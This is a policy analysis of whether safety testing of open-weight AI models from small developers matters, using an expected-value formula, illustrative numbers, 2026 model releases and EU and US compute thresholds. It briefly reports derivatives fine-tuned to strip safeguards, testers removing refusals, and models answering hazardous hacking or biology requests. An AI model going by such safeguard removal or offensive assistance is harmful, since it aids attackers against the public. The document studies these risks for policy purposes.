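Even an exact account of what small developers can build would settle only part of whether their lack of testing matters. A test reduces harm only if the model has a dangerous capability, people can't already get that capability elsewhere, the test finds it, and the developer then changes the release. The expected value of testing one release is therefore:

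value = chance of a dangerous capability × share of the danger that is new × chance that a test finds it × chance that the finding changes the release

Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions being met. A value of 1 would mean that the test is certain to keep one entirely new danger from the public. The formula gives equal weight to all dangers, so anyone comparing a hacking model with a biological one would also have to multiply each value by the expected harm.

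A developer's size mainly affects how likely its model is to be dangerous and how much of the danger is new. Whether a test finds the danger depends more on the tester's skill and effort than on the developer's size, and even a good tester can miss it. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer may not find the best software for running its model before release. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, so a tester who gave it a smaller token budget would have underestimated it.

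The developer decides whether a finding changes the release, and the record from 2026 is mixed. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights by the date it had planned at launch, although the British and American institutes had just found that the model helped with offensive work "without pushback", as Forkast notes. Moonshot did cut cyber-related training material from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a test that comes too late for one release may still influence the next.

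### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this table are invented and only show how the terms combine. The table compares five releases from large developers with a thousand from small ones.

| | Large releases | Small releases | Small releases, if more of the danger is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a dangerous capability | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
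| Share of the danger that is new | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a test finds it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the finding changes the release | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of testing one release | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Value of testing them all | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

In total, the small releases matter half as much as the large ones if 10% of their danger is new, equally if 20% is new, and twice as much if 40% is new. Two people could therefore agree on every other number and still disagree about which group matters more, because one thinks small developers mostly repeat what is already public and the other thinks they often add to it.

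They should still agree to send a single team of testers to a large release, because testing one is worth 400 times as much as testing a small release in the first scenario and 100 times as much in the second. Testing every small release makes sense only if each test is correspondingly cheap. If a thorough test of a large model cost $500,000 (another invented figure), a test of a small one would have to cost no more than $1,250 in the first scenario, or $5,000 in the second, to be equally good value. That might pay for an automated benchmark run, but not for specialists in biology or network security.

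Testers could do much better by choosing among the small releases. With these numbers, about 20 of the thousand are dangerous. Suppose testers look quickly at each model's purpose, training data and starting weights, and pick out 50 releases that include 15 of the dangerous ones. Each of the 50 then has a 0.3 chance of having a dangerous capability. With a new share of 0.4, each test is worth 0.018 and all 50 are worth 0.9. Testing these 50 gives three quarters of the value of testing all thousand, with a twentieth of the tests.

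The formula also leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a useful model, so it counts only the benefits of changing a release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, thinks people overstate this defensive benefit, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

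### Why similar releases add up to less

Adding up the value of a thousand tests is correct only if each dangerous release provides a different dangerous capability. If 20 small developers publish models with the same dangerous capability, the first makes it public and the other 19 add little. Comparing each model with what was public before the first release counts the same danger 20 times.

Overlap also makes each test less useful, because stopping one model achieves little if an equivalent comes out anyway. In the scenario with a new share of 0.4, a test has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of stopping any given dangerous release. Suppose the 20 dangerous models come in ten pairs, and the two in each pair can do the same thing. The capability stays out of public hands only if tests stop both, which has a chance of 0.15², or 0.0225, if the tests succeed independently. The total value is then:

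10 × 0.4 × 0.0225 = 0.09

This is less than a tenth of the 1.2 in the table, even though each dangerous model has only one equivalent. With larger groups of equivalent models, the value falls almost to zero. Real derivatives probably overlap much more than this, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned solely to disable safeguards.

Large releases overlap too. If every dangerous large release also had one equivalent, the same calculation would reduce their total from 0.6 to 0.09. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out within a few months of one another, so stopping one might have delayed the spread of its abilities by only weeks or months. The delay would still have some value if defenders used it.

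When many derivatives inherit a danger from the same original model, testing that model once can prevent all of those dangerous derivatives. The table doesn't include this benefit, so it probably understates the value of testing a popular original.

### What follows if small developers can do more or less

If only large firms can produce dangerous models, testing small developers' releases has close to zero value, because the chance that one has a dangerous capability is also close to zero. The testing gap that matters would then be at companies such as Moonshot, Z.AI, Meta and Amazon. Testers should concentrate on the few strongest open-weight releases each year, starting with those whose developers have published no tests of their own. The British and American institutes already work much like this.

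Small teams may also be able to copy dangerous capabilities without adding to them. A derivative of Kimi K3.1 Pro almost certainly keeps most of the original's hacking ability, but anyone can already download the original. If the chance of a dangerous capability is 0.9, the new share is 0.02, and the table's other numbers for small releases stay the same, a test is worth 0.0027. That is nine times the value for the average small release in the first scenario, but only about 1/44 of the value for a large release. The original developer's testing therefore matters most here, except for the occasional derivative that makes a capability available to people who couldn't have trained the model themselves.

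Copying from a closed model is different because the closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban users. The *International AI Safety Report* counts closed models among the alternatives that an open release should be judged against. But even if a small developer's student model can do nothing that its closed teacher can't, it might give people their first chance to use an ability without those controls. Testers should therefore look for distilled models that outperform the best open-weight model at a dangerous skill. They are unlikely to find many from small developers, because broadly copying a closed model's abilities has so far taken a large training operation.

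Small teams might instead add something new, but only in narrow fields. The average new share would then be a poor guide, because the share might be close to zero for most small releases and very high for a few. The important testing gap would be at groups working in biology or security, whatever their size. Testers would do much better to choose models by their field and training data than by their parameter count.

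Some specialised models show little sign of work on safety. *SciHazard*, a benchmark of hazardous scientific requests, compares 31 models. InternAgent, which specialises in science, refused only 8.3% of the requests and had the second-highest harm score (*SciHazard* (2026)). Open-source models as a group refused 44.0%, compared with 58.2% for closed ones, but the answers they gave were only slightly more harmful than those from closed models. These figures describe what the models would answer, so they don't establish that InternAgent can do anything dangerous that other models can't, which would be the reason to test it first.

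A specialised model is also easier to test than a general one, because testers need to cover only one field. The scientists who built it may be better qualified to judge it than a general AI company. A government laboratory with a few biologists could make a real difference by testing specialised models, but not by checking language models at random.

The most demanding possibility is that small teams can reach a dangerous level alone, by training models from scratch. They would probably get there years after the leading developers. If large developers had already published the weights of equally capable models, the small teams' models would add little danger, and the large developers' releases would still matter most.

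The result would be very different if large developers had stopped publishing weights above some level of capability. A small developer's model could then be the first downloadable one with a given ability, and its new share might be 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, a thousand such releases would total 2.7, more than four times the figure for the five large ones. The overlap problem makes 2.7 far too high, since only the first release to reach the level adds much. But one small developer could still undo the effect of every large developer's restraint, so its lack of testing would matter a great deal.

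Testers could track the small developers that pre-train large models, because far fewer do this than publish derivatives. Testers would need to watch those with efficient training methods, such as Magic's, or large amounts of borrowed compute.

In all these cases, the strongest original releases deserve thorough testing. The disagreement about small developers affects where the remaining testing effort should go, and it matters much more if large developers stop publishing their best weights.

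### Whether money brings testing

The calculation assumes that somebody tests large releases competently. Many people who worry about small developers assume this too, because large developers can afford testing, but several large developers have published little or no evidence of it.

Gaps in reporting are not new. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 29 major model releases and found that only 16 reported any numerical safety results, 11 of which relied on undisclosed private data. Developers reported TruthfulQA more often than any other public test, and many of them treated it as a measure of capability. Because the review counted safety tests of all kinds, at most 16 releases can have reported numerical results for dangerous capabilities.

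Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without a safety evaluation, soon after reportedly raising $500 million. Independent researchers published one later in the year, too late to affect the release. Cursor and Thinking Machines also built on the model, so a test before release would have informed their work as well as Moonshot's.

GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, is a similar case. CAISI notes that Z.AI published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking by attackers, or safeguards. According to The Next Web, the company published no safety framework for the model either. SaferAI then found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

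CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a harmful aim. The wording of the tasks may explain much of the difference between the two evaluations.

Z.AI may have run tests that it didn't publish. But lack of money probably doesn't explain why it published none, since investors valued the company at $65 billion in July. Two months after GLM-5.2, Z.AI published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks and had outsiders test the model before release (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Its ability to pay for testing can't have grown much in that time, so it must have become more worried about its model or more willing to act on the worry.

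A group with far less money can also arrange serious testing. The Swiss public consortium that trains its models on a national supercomputer released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026. Its core team has 23 people, mainly from two universities. The consortium trained the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens and then on about 2 trillion more. By the 6ND rule, this took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times what Arcee used for Trinity Large. That much compute would cost $10 million to $15 million at the prices used earlier.

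*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety team tested every candidate for release and recommended whether to publish it. The team tested in five languages and, for malicious uses, included versions with their refusals removed. Three outside organisations had early access: the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a Swiss defence research centre and Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for chemical, biological and nuclear protection. The team compared what the model offered with what people could already get. The model's answers about weapons added nothing to what is on the web, and Orange Cyberdefense found it significantly less useful for hacking than other common open-weight models.

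The team left biological weapons out of its main weapons scenario because making them takes specialised equipment, and it considered this reasonable for a medium-sized model. It removed the model's refusals but didn't try to train the model towards harmful tasks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the results provide less assurance about later modified versions. The team still published more results than Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, a more capable model from a much richer developer.

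The Swiss team could do this partly because government specialists helped. A private start-up of the same size might not get that help, so Apertus doesn't prove that most small developers could test their models equally well. But it suggests that giving small developers access to public laboratories could close much of the gap without each having to hire its own experts.

A large developer that skips testing also leaves a much bigger gap than a small one. If nobody tests a large release in the table, the loss is 0.12, the same as for 400 small releases in the first scenario. Outsiders can fill part of this gap, but only if they get access before the weights are public. The British and American institutes had that access to Kimi K3, while SaferAI and CAISI published their findings on GLM-5.2 after anyone could download it.

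### Where existing laws draw the line

Lawmakers have already had to decide which developers to worry about. They did so by setting thresholds, most of which are based on training compute.

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. A model that can generate language, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, such as parameter count or training data size (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since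 2 August 2026.

Arcee's Trinity Large used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well above the lower threshold but only about an eighth of the higher one, 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger Apertus model is also below the higher threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be just above it, before counting any reinforcement learning, if Moonshot pre-trained it on 17 trillion tokens.

Under a separate EU rule, people who modify someone else's model normally become the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Their duties then cover only the modification (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)). If they can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission expects few current modifications to exceed the limit (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission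 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)).

Fine-tuning Trinity Large on a billion tokens uses far less than a third of the model's original training compute. To pass that limit, a developer would have to train it on about 5.7 trillion tokens, which would cost $600,000 to $900,000 at the prices given earlier. Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare exception, because Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the original model.

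The limit rises with the size of the original model. Modifying Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to cost about $5 million to $7 million before the rule applied. A small team can therefore do far more to a very capable model than to a weak one without taking on any duties as a provider. This makes sense if the original developer's tests cover what later modifiers might do, but much less sense if the developer ran no such tests.

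California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 77 times the compute Arcee used. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also counts the compute for later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses almost the same definition. Many of Anthropic's models from 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a small developer is unlikely to reach the threshold soon.

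New York's law originally went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute (Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026)). Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that dropped the clause on distillation (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amended definition mentions only the compute threshold (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)).

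Removing the clause barely changed how small developers are regulated. The original duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, five times Arcee's whole budget for its four models. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a small student model costs about $1,000, also far below the $5 million minimum.

The table shows how each law treats Trinity Large, a typical derivative of it, and a model that a small developer has distilled from a closed frontier model for less than $5 million.

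| Law | Trinity Large | Trinity Large fine-tuned on a billion tokens | Small developer's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | general-purpose, but below the systemic-risk threshold | not a new model | depends on its own compute |
| California SB 53 | below the threshold | below the threshold | no separate rule |
| New York, December 2025 version | below the threshold | below the threshold | too cheap for the distillation clause |
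| New York, final version | below the threshold | below the threshold | no separate rule |

A small team that fine-tunes a model above the 10²⁶ threshold is a harder case. The New York definition adds the compute for fine-tuning to the original total, so the fine-tuned model could count as a frontier model. But the text seems to exempt the team, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or plan to use, compute above the threshold. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

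A developer that passes the compute threshold doesn't take on the full set of duties either. In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. In New York, a smaller frontier developer has to publish information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. So if a small company managed to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model alone, it wouldn't have to report any tests for dangerous capabilities.

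The revenue limit also exempts some companies that aren't small in any ordinary sense. Z.AI's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would pass $500 million in 2028.

New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because another AI model already provides the same information. This unusual approach to marginal risk guards against the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds only a little risk compared with earlier ones but the total keeps growing.

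The final New York law does less than the original version to tie a model's release to its test results. The original prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly independent audit. Hochul's amendments removed both provisions, which brought the law into line with California's. Developers must publish more about their testing, but neither law directly forbids them from releasing a model that does badly in tests.

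None of these laws is well suited to small teams that might add dangerous capabilities in narrow fields. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, is above the EU's lower compute threshold, but it generates DNA sequences, not language, images or video. New York's law covers only models with broad training data and general abilities. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, which California's law does not.

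California lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state might then need more legislation (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)). From January 2027, a state department will review the law's definitions every year, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk.

Those reviews could matter soon. A developer with Arcee's compute may be able to match today's 10²⁵ FLOP models within a year or two, while still using less training compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far less than California's and New York's.
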